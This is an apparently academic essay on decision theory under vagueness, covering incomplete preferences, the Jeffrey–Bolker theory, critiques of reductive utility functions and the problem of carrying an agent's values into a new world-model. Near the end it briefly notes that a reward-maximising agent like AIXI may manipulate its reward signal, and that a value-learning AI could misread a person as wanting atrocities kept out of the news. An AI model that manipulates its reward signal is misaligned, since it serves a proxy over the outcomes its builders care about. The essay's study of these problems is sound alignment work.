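A degree theorist can spread this jump over many door handles. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) describes one way to measure a statement's degree of truth, as the share of precisifications on which it is true. Flat 50 is tasteful on ten of the twenty boundaries, so its degree of tastefulness is 0.5. The rule multiplies this by the 100 euros that tastefulness is worth, which gives flat 50 a value of 50 euros for taste. The lower rent adds 60 euros, for a total of 110, compared with 100 for flat 70.

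This gives her a complete and transitive ordering, in which each door handle between flats 40 and 60 is worth 5 euros a month. But within the borderline range, the rule has replaced her original desire with a graded desire for better fixtures.

The result also depends on where the borderline range begins and ends. If the boundary could be anywhere from 41 to 70, flat 50 would be tasteful on only ten of the thirty possible boundaries. It would get 33 for taste and 60 for the rent, and flat 70 would win by about 7. Nobody can say exactly where the range begins and ends, so the degree theorist has to make arbitrary choices too. These choices matter less than the choice of a single sharp boundary, because moving either end of the range by one flat changes the result by less than three euros.

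An epistemic theorist also gets a margin of 10, but does so by treating the boundary as an unknown fact. If the flat-hunter thinks all twenty possible boundaries are equally likely, choosing flat 50 gives her a 50% chance of gaining 60 euros a month and a 50% chance of losing 40, for an average gain of 10.

On this view flat 50 is a gamble, and a cautious person might reasonably prefer flat 70. On the degree view there is no gamble, because flat 50 is half tasteful and there is nothing more to know. If the boundary is an unknown fact, learning it would let her take flat 50 when both flats are tasteful and flat 70 otherwise. Her average gain over always taking flat 70 would then rise from 10 euros a month to 30, so the information would be worth 20 euros a month, whereas on the degree view it would be worth nothing. However, epistemic theorists think nobody can find the boundary, so she could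 never buy this information.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong calls these two conditions uncertainty and fuzziness. More knowledge can remove uncertainty but not fuzziness. Armstrong imagines a hundred simulations of a person who has never thought about population ethics, in which she encounters the subject in slightly different ways. She comes to favor total welfare in 45 of them, average welfare in 15, and a compromise in 40. An observer with all these results knows everything about what she might come to think, but must still decide how to treat the split. He could adopt the most common view, weight the three views by how often they occur, or weight them equally.

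Armstrong is interested in AI systems that have to infer what people value. Such a system could use the 45% in its calculations much like a probability, but more data wouldn't settle which view was hers. The same distinction matters for the flat-hunter, because expected utility theory justifies averaging only if the 0.5 measures her ignorance. If it measures fuzziness, averaging is a decision about how to interpret her desire and needs some other justification.

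### Requiring every boundary to agree

Under the remaining rule, one flat is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every boundary. Flat 50 wins on some boundaries and flat 70 wins on others, so the rule doesn't rank them. This doesn't mean the flat-hunter is indifferent. If she were, a one-euro discount on flat 50 would make her prefer it. With that discount, flat 50 wins by 61 euros or loses by 39, depending on the boundary, so the rule still doesn't rank the flats. The total saving has to reach 100 euros before flat 50 is at least as good on every boundary.

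Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested in 1944 that preferences with gaps might lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they didn't develop the idea. Aumann wrote in 1962 that it was unclear how to carry it out. Dubra and colleagues carry it out with a set of utility functions. Lottery *p* is at least as good as lottery *q* exactly when *p* has at least as high an expected utility as *q* under every function in the set. They prove that transitive preferences have such a representation exactly when they satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity. The theorem assumes that the set of possible outcomes is compact, as any finite set is.

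The flat-hunter's set contains twenty functions, one for each boundary. Each function assigns 100 points to a flat that is tasteful on that boundary and 0 to one that isn't, then subtracts the rent. This preserves every ranking that holds however she draws the line and keeps her preferences transitive. She loses completeness and some of her original indifference. At the same rent, flat 51 is at least as good as flat 50 on every boundary and better on one, so she now prefers it. If flat 50 is a cent cheaper, the rule no longer ranks them.

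Dubra and colleagues also show that different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. For example, adding an average of the functions to the set makes no difference, because an option that is at least as good as another on every boundary is also at least as good on average. The degree theorist's utility function is such an average, with equal weights. It therefore agrees with every ranking that the set supports, and it also ranks the options that the set leaves unranked. But other weights would rank those options differently, and the set gives no reason to choose equal ones.

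### Making a choice without a ranking

A set of utility functions describes the flat-hunter's preferences but doesn't determine which flat she should rent. Williams approaches this problem with a thought experiment. Alpha cares only about himself and is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet, from which someone called Omega will emerge. If Alpha invests 100 dollars now, Omega will receive thousands. Williams first supposes that Alpha has a 50% chance of surviving as Omega. Investing has a utility of 100 if he survives and −100 if he doesn't, for an average of 0. Spending the money on parties instead has a utility of 10 if he survives and −90 if he doesn't, for an average of −40, so Alpha should invest.

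Now suppose the machine instead makes it indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. The four utilities are the same, but there are no longer probabilities to weight them by. Williams considers a rule called Caprice, under which Alpha may choose any option that is best on at least one precisification. Investing is best if Omega is Alpha and refusing is best otherwise, so Alpha may do either. Williams then adds a rule called Randomize, which requires Alpha to choose at random, giving each option a probability equal to the share of precisifications on which it is best.

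Under Randomize, the flat-hunter has a 50% chance of choosing flat 50. Williams means that she should simply pick a flat, without being disposed in advance to pick one or the other, not that she should toss a coin. Caprice forbids tossing a coin, because the toss isn't the best option on any boundary. If both flats are tasteful, the toss is on average 30 euros a month worse than flat 50. If only flat 70 is tasteful, the toss is on average 20 euros a month worse than flat 70.

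The size of the saving also makes no difference until it reaches 100 euros. If flat 50 were only one euro cheaper, it would come out 1 euro ahead on half the boundaries and 99 euros behind on the rest, yet she would still choose it half the time, which is hard to accept. Under the degree rule, she would take flat 50 only if it saved her at least 50 euros, which seems more sensible. Williams regards the lack of compromise as characteristic of the theory, and argues that a threshold like the 50-euro one makes sense only if vagueness is a matter of ignorance or degrees. That may well be right, but then the one-euro case is some evidence for those accounts.

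A person who may choose either way each time seems easy to exploit. The estate agent could again offer her a cent for every move down the row, and Caprice alone would let her accept every offer until she reached flat 0. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams therefore adds that earlier choices constrain later ones. A sequence of choices is acceptable only if at least one precisification makes all of them acceptable.

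This is enough to stop the estate agent. The flat-hunter can move from flat 100 to flat 60, because all those flats are tasteful on every boundary. Moving from flat 60 to flat 59 is acceptable unless the boundary is at 60, moving to flat 58 is acceptable unless it is at 59, and so on. By the time she reaches flat 41, her moves are all acceptable only if the boundary is at 41. The next move would then take her from a tasteful flat to a tacky one for a cent, so she has to stop. If she applies Randomize at each step to the boundaries she hasn't yet ruled out, she is equally likely to stop at any flat from 60 to 41, so in effect she picks a sharp boundary at random as she goes.

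*Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* objects to Williams's theory and defends the view that no requirement of rationality is essentially about how a person's attitudes or choices fit together over time. This view is appealing because, if the flat-hunter woke up in flat 45 with no memory of how she got there, it is hard to see why her forgotten moves should limit what she may do next. But someone who gives up the constraint needs another way to stop her from moving all the way down the row.

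### The precision fallacy

Suppose the threat of exploitation convinces the flat-hunter that she ought to have a complete and transitive ordering. Thoma grants that rationality requires such an ordering, but denies that the requirement settles how good each flat is for her. Thinking that it does is what Thoma calls the "precision fallacy".

Thoma finds the fallacy in welfare economics. Economists usually measure people's welfare by what those people prefer, so as not to impose a view of what is good for them. But people often choose inconsistently, so many economists try to work out which consistent preferences to attribute to them, a practice critics call "preference purification". Some critics object that it assumes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences that ordinary psychology distorts. Thoma agrees that this assumption is implausible, because someone who wants flat A on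 Monday and flat B on Tuesday isn't always acting against her own better judgement.

A more plausible version uses the preferences that people ought to have, given their desires. The reasoning is roughly:

- Rationality requires people's preferences to fit expected utility theory.
- So someone with vague desires ought to make her preferences precise.
- So economists can measure her welfare by those precise preferences.

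The last step doesn't follow, because she may be able to adopt any of several precise orderings, and neither the theory nor her desires determine which. An economist who draws the boundary at flat 50 will conclude that renting flat 70 is a mistake costing her 60 euros a month, while one who draws it at flat 51 will conclude that renting flat 50 is a mistake costing her 40. Until she makes her preferences precise, there may be no fact about which economist is right.

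Vague words are only one source of the problem. A person may not have settled how much floor space would make up for a longer commute, even if she can measure both exactly. Her attitude to risk can be unsettled too. People who choose as Allais predicted can become consistent by taking either the safer option in both choices or the riskier one in both. Thoma suspects that often nothing about them determines which pair of choices better reflects their attitude to risk.

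If she made her preferences precise by refining the desire itself, her welfare is determinate. If she kept the vague desire and only picked a cut-off for making choices, Thoma argues, it may still be indeterminate whether flat 50 would be better for her than flat 70. Thoma thinks picking a cut-off fits better with the economists' aim of helping people achieve their own ends, because asking her to refine the desire treats one of those ends as mistaken.

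An epistemic theorist could reply that "tasteful" has a sharp boundary, so there is already a fact about which flat satisfies her desire. But the economists couldn't discover this fact, and the reply doesn't obviously extend to trade-offs she has never settled. So the fallacy seems real, even if it occurs less often on some theories of vagueness.

It may also lead policymakers to correct choices that aren't mistakes, at some cost to people's autonomy, and to settle the indeterminate cases according to their own values. Thoma points out that writers on "nudging" (steering people's choices without forbidding any option) tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier of two foods. Similarly, some economists correct people's risky choices in a way that assumes people should be neutral about risk.

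Thoma describes two alternatives. One is to use welfare rankings with gaps, as the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose. Their method ranks two options if a person consistently prefers one of them in different contexts, and can leave them unranked if her preference changes with the context for no identifiable reason. This still allows some recommendations, for instance about pension plan defaults. The other is to judge people's welfare partly by an outside standard, such as health. Thoma thinks economists who do this should say so openly, and that their choice of standard should be under democratic control.

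### Vagueness or a fourth relation

The gap in the ranking between flats 50 and 70 comes from the vagueness of "tasteful". The source of the gap between the army and the church is less obvious. Broome thinks it is also vagueness, because "better" is itself vague. On this view, the army is better, the church is better, or they are equally good, but it is indeterminate which.

Williams defends this view with an example about two charities. A donation could do 20 units of good for the arts or 25 units for homeless people. Suppose the arts get a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, relieving homelessness gets the rest, and no weight in this range is uniquely correct. At 0.4, the arts charity scores 20 × 0.4 = 8 and the homelessness charity scores 25 × 0.6 = 15. At 0.6, they score 12 and 10. Adding one unit to the arts charity's score gives 9 against 15, or 13 against 10, so it remains indeterminate which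 donation is better, just as it does with the flats after the one-euro discount.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has a different explanation. Chang thinks that two things can be comparable although neither is better and they aren't equally good. They are then "on a par", which is a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, examines one of Chang's main arguments for this, which compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo:

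- Neither is more creative than the other, and they aren't equally creative.
- Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and terrible sculptor, so Mozart and Talentlessi are comparable.
- A series of small improvements, each in a single respect, leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo.
- No such improvement can turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't.
- So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and some fourth relation must hold between them.

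This looks very much like a sorites argument. Chang anticipated the objection and replied that difficult comparisons aren't borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good". Elson accepts this for the sake of argument, but points out that "comparable with Mozart" could still be vague. Some sculptors between Talentlessi and Michelangelo might be borderline while Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with Mozart, just as a millionaire can be definitely rich although "rich" has no sharp boundary.

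If "comparable with Mozart" is vague, the claim about small improvements is a tolerance principle, and we should expect it to seem true whether or not it is. If "comparable with Mozart" is sharp, then some small improvement does make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, unless all the sculptors are comparable with him. The claim about small improvements denies that any improvement does this, so Chang would have to defend it separately, and the series of sculptors would add nothing. Elson's criticism is convincing but, as Elson acknowledges, it doesn't show that parity is impossible. Elson favours a version of the vagueness view but thinks that Broome's own defence of it fails.

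Chang also argues from how people feel after making a difficult choice. Suppose Jack has to classify Herbert, a borderline case of baldness, as bald or not bald. He can choose arbitrarily and think no more about it. But someone who has to choose between repaying a debt and sending the money to people in urgent need may go on wondering whether she did the right thing. Chang concludes that choices like the second aren't about borderline cases.

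Williams replies that Jack is untroubled only because nothing important depends on where he puts Herbert. Suppose instead that Alpha can enjoy a holiday now if Omega does hard labour later, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha would then be imposing the labour either on herself or on someone else, and deciding by a coin toss would seem callous. This reply seems fair, since Chang's example changes the stakes as well as the source of the difficulty.

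The example of the flats also shows that vagueness alone can produce gaps that a small improvement doesn't close, so such gaps are not good evidence for parity. But they don't show that every gap comes from vagueness. We can't use the mathematics to determine which kind a gap is, because a set of utility functions can represent both.

The two explanations have different implications for anyone who wants a single utility function. If the gap comes from vagueness, each function in the set is an admissible way to complete the ordering, so picking one arbitrarily is not a definite mistake. If the options are on a par, every such function is definitely wrong about them, because it ranks one above the other or ranks them as equally good.

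## Ranking propositions instead of complete worlds

The flat-hunter's twenty utility functions assign numbers to flats whose fixtures and rent she knows exactly. Even that description falls far short of a complete possible world, because it leaves out the neighbours, the commute and everything that will happen to her there. Some decision theorists think people don't need to rank worlds, because they can directly rank propositions such as "I live in a tasteful flat". This might seem to help with vague categories, since an ordering of propositions can include the category itself.

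### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage developed the version of expected utility theory that economists know best. In this theory, an act leads to some consequence in each possible state of the world. In an example from Savage (1972), a man making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If it is rotten, the first act ruins the other five eggs, and the second leaves him with a five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash.

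These descriptions leave out a great deal. For instance, the cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, in which case Savage would have him distinguish four states instead of two. But a cook who always refined his description like this would end up choosing a plan for the rest of his life, with every detail settled for every possible state of the world. Savage calls that "utterly ridiculous" and adds that nobody could plan even a picnic this way. People instead reason about what he calls small worlds, simplified situations with few states and consequences. Savage could not give exact rules for choosing one. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage's modern followers nevertheless treat his theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

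A consequence in a small world always leaves some further outcomes uncertain. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks cramp and drowning are.

Savage shows that treating such a consequence as final can also misrepresent what someone believes. Suppose a restful night is worth 9 units more to the sleeper than a bad one if she has to work the next day, but only 1 unit more if she doesn't. She thinks the two are equally likely. Compared with a bad night, a guaranteed restful night is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 units. An arrangement that gives her a restful night if she has to work, and a bad night otherwise, is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 units. An observer who assumes that a restful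 night always has the same value will see that the arrangement is worth 90% as much as the guarantee and conclude that she is 90% sure she has to work. Her preferences can satisfy all of Savage's axioms within the small world, so they don't reveal the error. Savage thought there was little danger of being misled like this, but had no practical test to rule it out.

The obvious remedy is to describe consequences more fully, but the more detailed they are, the more impossible acts Savage's theorem requires an agent to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who likes lemonade better on hot days, so that "I drink lemonade" has to become "I drink lemonade in hot weather". The theorem requires preferences over every way of assigning consequences to states, so one of the acts she has to rank gives her lemonade in hot weather if the weather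 is cold.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

Savage remarks in a footnote that a small world doesn't need states, because a suitable collection of events is enough. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a theory on a similar idea in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its main theorem. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, people's beliefs and preferences are both about propositions. "It rains", "I sleep well" and "I take the quiet room" each have a probability *P* and a desirability *V*. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true.

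If *A* and *B* can't both be true, the desirability of "*A* or *B*" is:

*V*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*)*V*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)*V*(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)]

For example, the sleeper might have a restful night in two ways. In *A*, she sleeps well unaided, which has a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of 10. In *B*, she sleeps well because of a pill that leaves her groggy, which has a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 2. If she learned only that the night would be restful, she would be 75% sure of *A* (0.3/0.4) and 25% sure of *B* (0.1/0.4). The desirability of a restful night is therefore 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.

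The desirability of a category therefore changes with beliefs about its instances. If the two probabilities were swapped, a restful night would have a desirability of (1 + 0.6)/0.4 = 4, although she likes each kind of night as much as before. If both probabilities doubled, to 0.6 and 0.2, the desirability would still be 8, because only their ratio matters.

One of Bolker's axioms, Averaging, requires "*A* or *B*" to rank between *A* and *B*, or level with them if they are equally good. So a category can't be more desirable than all its instances. Someone who values restfulness for its own sake can still have preferences that fit the theory, but only if this makes each kind of restful night more desirable to her. We can't tell from the high desirability of "I have a restful night" alone whether she values the category or only the things that usually come with it.

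The theorem also assumes that every proposition in the ranking can be divided further. "I sleep well unaided" divides into cases where she has to work the next day and cases where she doesn't, and each of those divides again according to how some coin would land. Broome points out that, as a result, no proposition in the ranking describes a single world, and the desirability of every proposition depends partly on beliefs. One can still think of propositions as sets of worlds without having to evaluate the worlds one by one. The sleeper can consider tomorrow's work when it matters to her choice and ignore it otherwise, and the averaging rule keeps her more detailed evaluations consistent with her simpler ones. Joyce (1999), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, calls this "a neat solution to the problem of small worlds".

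To prove that suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist, Bolker needs preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous, and that satisfy Averaging and a further axiom called Impartiality, which Jeffrey admitted "is there because we need it". Impartiality concerns a test of whether two equally good propositions, *A* and *B*, are equally probable. The test compares "*A* or *C*" with "*B* or *C*", where *C* is a better proposition. If *A* is less probable than *B*, then "*A* or *C*" is better, because *C* is more likely to be the one that is true. If the two are equally good, *A* and *B* are equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever *C* is used.

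The theorem doesn't determine a unique set of probabilities. Suppose the sleeper thinks a restful night and a bad night equally likely, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. Someone else gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and desirabilities of 2/3 and −2. In general, his numbers come from multiplying each of her probabilities by 1 + *V*/2, where *V* is her desirability for that proposition, and dividing *V* by the same amount. As long as nothing has a desirability of −2 or less for her, they both rank every proposition in the same order. An observer who knew only their rankings could not tell which of them was more confident of a restful night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is one reason economists have largely ignored the theory, since they prefer to infer beliefs from preferences. The alternative is to ask people about their beliefs separately, which seems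 reasonable if the desirability of a category depends on those beliefs.

Philosophers instead object that desirability measures how welcome a proposition would be as news. Broome illustrates this with a game between you and your twin. You get 5 each if you both act nicely and 1 each if you both act nastily. If only one of you acts nastily, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. If you are 90% sure that your twin will act as you do, the desirability of acting nicely is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and that of acting nastily is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But you have no influence on your twin, and you do better by acting nastily whatever she does. Most people therefore think the theory is wrong to recommend acting nicely.

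Broome and Joyce both defend Jeffrey's theory as a theory of valuing, even if it has faults as a theory of choice. The distinction also matters for categories such as "restful night". A restful night might be good news to the sleeper partly because it would suggest that she isn't ill. That makes the proposition that she has a restful night more desirable, but it doesn't give her a reason to take a sleeping pill.

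### Demski's case against reductive utility

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses the Jeffrey–Bolker theory to criticise a view that Demski, an AI researcher, calls "reductive utility". It has three tenets:

- A world is, more or less, a complete physical configuration of the universe.
- A rational agent's preferences are represented by a function that gives each world a number.
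- A computer could calculate that number to any desired precision.

If a world is an arrangement of quarks and someone cares about beauty or consciousness, her utility function must contain something like a detector for beautiful or conscious arrangements. She also can't be uncertain about beauty once she knows where all the quarks are, because the physical description is supposed to determine everything relevant to utility.

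The flat-hunter would need a detector for taste that returns a definite number for flat 50, so whoever built it would first have to choose a sharp boundary, a degree or some other way to deal with borderline flats. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, she can have beliefs and preferences about tasteful flats without any rule for deriving taste from physics. Demski says the theory puts tables and chairs on an equal footing with quarks, since people infer both from experience.

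Demski objects to the third tenet with the example of a button that gives you 10 units of utility if you ever push it and −10 if you never do. We can write each possible history as an endless row of digits, with a 1 for the day you push the button and a 0 for every other day. A program that calculates the utility can search for a 1 and return 10 when it finds one, but if you never push the button, the search never ends. No program can avoid this problem, because you could still push the button after any finite number of zeros.

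An agent that evaluates propositions doesn't have to finish this search. It needs only a probability that it will ever push the button, which it can revise each day. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 for never pushing, 1/4 for pushing on day one, 1/8 for day two, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at first, falls to about −3.3 after one day without a push, and to −6 after two. Pushing the button now is worth 10, so the agent pushes it immediately.

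The button case resembles the row of flats because one more day's delay never makes a difference but endless delay is a disaster. However, the preferences about the button are complete and transitive. All the worlds in which you push the button are equally good, and the world in which you never push it is worse. No finite series of one-day delays leads from pushing the button to never pushing it. The proposition "the button is pushed at some time" is also precise, so the example isn't evidence about vagueness, though it is a problem for computable utility.

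Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, agrees in comments on Demski's essay that it is a mistake to make people state their values in terms of microscopic physics, but thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker theory only hints at a solution. The theory doesn't specify the language in which an agent forms propositions, or how the agent should revise their desirability after an observation. Kosoy also thinks the problem can be solved without giving up utility functions. A utility function can be about people, for example, as long as it comes with a model of what a person is. The agent can then use physics to help predict what will happen to people. Kosoy adds that the model could have a fuzzy boundary, within a framework that allows uncertainty no single probability can express.

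Demski answers that such a model would be hard to write down, and that it is unclear what it would contain for someone who values beauty whether or not anyone observes it. Kosoy claims only that the model exists, and finds the beauty example too ill-defined to be a counterexample. Kosoy's main point seems right, because a utility function can be about whatever its author chooses. But a description of the world only in terms of people is incomplete, so Kosoy's reply also abandons the first tenet. Demski accepts Kosoy's approach as one way to avoid that tenet.

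Kosoy doubts that anyone needs utility functions that no program can compute, like the one in the button example. Such functions can leave an agent with no best plan. If pushing the button on day *n* were worth 10 − 1/*n*, for example, waiting one more day would always be better, but waiting forever would be the worst option. Demski suggests judging such an agent by whether its losses stay within some limit.

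Kosoy also describes a case in which evaluating propositions doesn't help. Someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pushed on day *n* exactly if the program stops after *n* steps. Checking what happens on any given day is easy. But the probability that the button is ever pushed equals the probability that a random program eventually stops, which provably no program can calculate. In reply to another commenter, Demski suggests not requiring the probability of "ever" to equal the sum of the probabilities for the separate days, because no agent could check infinitely many of them. The agent could then use a number it can calculate, but that number might be wrong.

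Demski later conceded that the essay didn't make much of a case against utility functions. It shows a plausible alternative to a view that combines several assumptions, and one can reject some of them without rejecting the others. Demski also notes that averaging any utility function over worlds, using their probabilities, gives desirabilities for propositions. The Jeffrey–Bolker approach is therefore more general, and adopting it doesn't require denying that worlds have utilities.

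### Complete rankings of propositions

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, compare Savage's theory with Jeffrey's by two standards. "Richness" means that a theory covers every proposition an agent can seriously consider, including propositions about her own acts. "Austerity" means that it doesn't make her rank things she thinks impossible. They argue that Savage's theory meets neither standard. It gives the agent no probabilities for her own acts, and it makes her rank acts she thinks impossible, such as one that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory meets both standards, because her own acts are propositions and she can leave out any proposition she considers impossible.

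One commenter argued that Savage's theory can be rich too if one stretches the meanings of "state", "action" and "consequence". They also suggested that Jeffrey's theory requires more of an agent, because her preferences have to cover a more structured set of things. Another commenter asked about incomplete preferences. Herrmann and colleagues replied that the standard theory assumes complete and consistent preferences, but that one can weaken those axioms and still rank propositions.

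In one respect, the standard theory demands more than a ranking of worlds, because it also requires a ranking of propositions. Three worlds give seven propositions, not counting the impossible one, and ten worlds give 1,023. The averaging rule provides many of the comparisons, but only for someone who already has probabilities and desirabilities. Joyce would again ask only that people be able to extend their preferences to a full ranking, but that doesn't help anyone whose preferences are inconsistent.

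The flat-hunter's ranking of the propositions "I rent flat 0", "I rent flat 1" and so on violates transitivity exactly as her ranking of the flats did. She can consistently prefer "I rent a tasteful flat" to "I rent a tacky flat", but her ranking becomes intransitive when she uses that preference to rank particular flats.

### Vague propositions

The standard theory also assumes ordinary logic, in which every proposition is either true or false. "My flat is tasteful or it isn't" therefore has a probability of 1, even for flat 50. The flat-hunter can evaluate flat 50 by dividing "I rent flat 50" into the case where it is tasteful and the case where it isn't. If she gives each a probability of one half, the flat's doubtful tastefulness is worth 50 euros a month under the averaging rule, the same figure she got by treating the boundary as an unknown fact. She gets a complete and transitive ranking,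 but no new way of dealing with borderline flats.

Spencer's example of Harry, the borderline bald man, gives some support for using probabilities in this way. On Spencer's account, propositions still obey ordinary logic, but a vague proposition can be true in one possibility and false in another even when no precise description distinguishes the two. If so, worlds in the physicist's sense are too coarse to settle whether a flat is tasteful, which is another reason not to start from them.

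Philosophers disagree about whether vague propositions should have any such role. In the chapter *Vagueness and Decision*, Bacon explains that if vagueness is basically a feature of language, it is natural to think that a person's attitudes to precise propositions completely determine what it is rational for her to do. Once her attitudes to precisely described fixtures and rents were fixed, her desire for a tasteful flat would make no further difference to her rational choice. Bacon also considers how to formulate decision theory if some propositions are vague.

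A more radical option is to change the logic. In *Probability and nonclassical logic*, Williams (2013) discusses probability for people who reject ordinary logic, for instance because of vague propositions, and includes a decision theory in Jeffrey's style. Nicholas Smith, who holds that truth comes in degrees, thinks that a person's degree of belief in a proposition should equal the degree of truth she expects it to have. On his account, if the flat-hunter knows that "flat 50 is tasteful" is half true, she should believe it to degree 0.5. Keefe (2016) argues against this account in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*.

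The flat-hunter's case suggests one reason for doubt. Suppose she is about to get either flat 0 or flat 100, with equal chances. Under Smith's rule, she should believe to degree 0.5 that her flat will be tasteful, as she should for flat 50. The averaging formula then gives the gamble and flat 50 the same desirability. But she might pay to learn the gamble's result before she signs the lease, and on the degree view there is no such information to learn about flat 50.

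## Carrying values over to a new picture of the world

Whether people rank worlds or propositions, they have to describe them in some vocabulary. That vocabulary comes from a world-model, an internal picture of what exists and how it behaves. When people replace their world-model with a better one, a value stated in the old terms may have no clear meaning in the new ones.

Suppose the sleeper has always wanted long, unbroken sleep, and thinks of herself as either asleep or awake at any moment. Then she buys a sleep tracker and learns that sleep comes in several stages and that she, like most people, wakes briefly many times a night without remembering it. In her new picture, no night has ever been unbroken, and "long" could refer to all the stages together or only to the deep ones. She is sure of everything the tracker records, but she no longer knows what would satisfy her old wish.

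*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a starker example. An artificial agent wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its utility function calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so the function no longer has defined inputs. De Blanc calls this an "ontological crisis", after "ontology", the philosophical term for an account of what exists. It is a particular problem for the "reductive" view of utility that Demski criticises, because a function defined on particles works only as long as the agent keeps the same physics.

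This can happen even when the old category is precise. "Awake at no time between eleven and seven" was a precise condition in the sleeper's old picture of the world.

An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, a theoretical design by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. The signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Similarly, someone who cared only about the number on her sleep tracker could improve it by putting the tracker on a person who sleeps better.

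### Values about things nobody observes

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that most human values can run into this kind of problem. People sense light and sound, but they value trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they have to infer. Like "blegg" in the factory, these are latent variables. A person's utility function, if she has one, therefore takes its inputs from her own world-model.

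Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing her snapshots of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one of these worlds, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. She can't examine a whole world, so she will probably miss the genocide unless the AI already considers it important enough to show her. If she misses it, she will rank that world about as high as a similar one without a genocide. If some snapshots do include mass graves, most likely in pictures of news broadcasts, she will rank those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that she wants genocides to stay out of the news.

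Her rankings reflect her estimate of how good each world is, but she wants the world to be good, not the estimate to be high. In the same way, someone who wants other people to be happy doesn't just want them to look happy to her. She may also value the happiness of strangers her choices will never affect, so even a perfect record of her behaviour wouldn't show how much she values it.

The AI could instead describe the actions it might take and ask her to rank them. But her ranking is useful only if she can predict what the actions would do, and some actions may not fit into her world-model at all. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which a premodern thinker might have had no way to understand.

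Wentworth isn't relying on human irrationality. The argument assumes an agent with consistent probabilities and a utility function, and even this agent's latent variables can fail an outside helper in several ways:

- They may not match anything in the world or in the helper's model. People have concepts of ghosts and of perpetual motion machines.
- The agent's observations may not settle them. Even a perfect reasoner can't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video.
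- The agent may never have thought about them, as with the happiness of a stranger she doesn't know exists.
- The agent's whole model may predict badly, so that its variables correspond to nothing in particular.

A helper who uses the agent's model of the world will repeat that model's mistakes, but the agent's values may be undefined in a better model. The "pointers problem" is to work out what, if anything, the variables in one model correspond to in the world or in another model.

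Ghosts are Wentworth's most vivid example, but probably not the hardest. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts and learns that there are none only has to decide whether she wanted no ghost to be unhappy, which is true, or some ghost to be happy, which is false. "Unbroken sleep" is harder to carry over, because several things in the new picture partly fit it.

### De Blanc's translation between two models

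De Blanc proposes a procedure for moving a utility function from an old model to a new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the action and the current state determine the probability of moving to each state, and the new state determines the probability of each observation. A model therefore consists of one table of probabilities for each action and one for the observations. The procedure starts with the two models, which must have the same possible actions and observations, and a utility function for the old model's states.

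The aim is to map each new state to a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. De Blanc requires the mapping to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical except for the names, the mapping should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so.

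De Blanc also uses a mapping in the opposite direction, and scores the pair by how well each model can simulate the other:

1. Translate a new state into old states.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Translate the prediction back into new states.
4. Compare it with what the new model predicts directly.

The score covers every state and action. It includes the same test starting from the old model, and a test of whether translated states lead to the right observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the two mappings with the smallest total divergence.

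In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc used a simple search that starts from random mappings and keeps making small improvements. Different runs produced different mappings, and this table shows the best of ten. The last column applies that mapping to another goal, which de Blanc doesn't discuss.

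| New location | Old location | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the second location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

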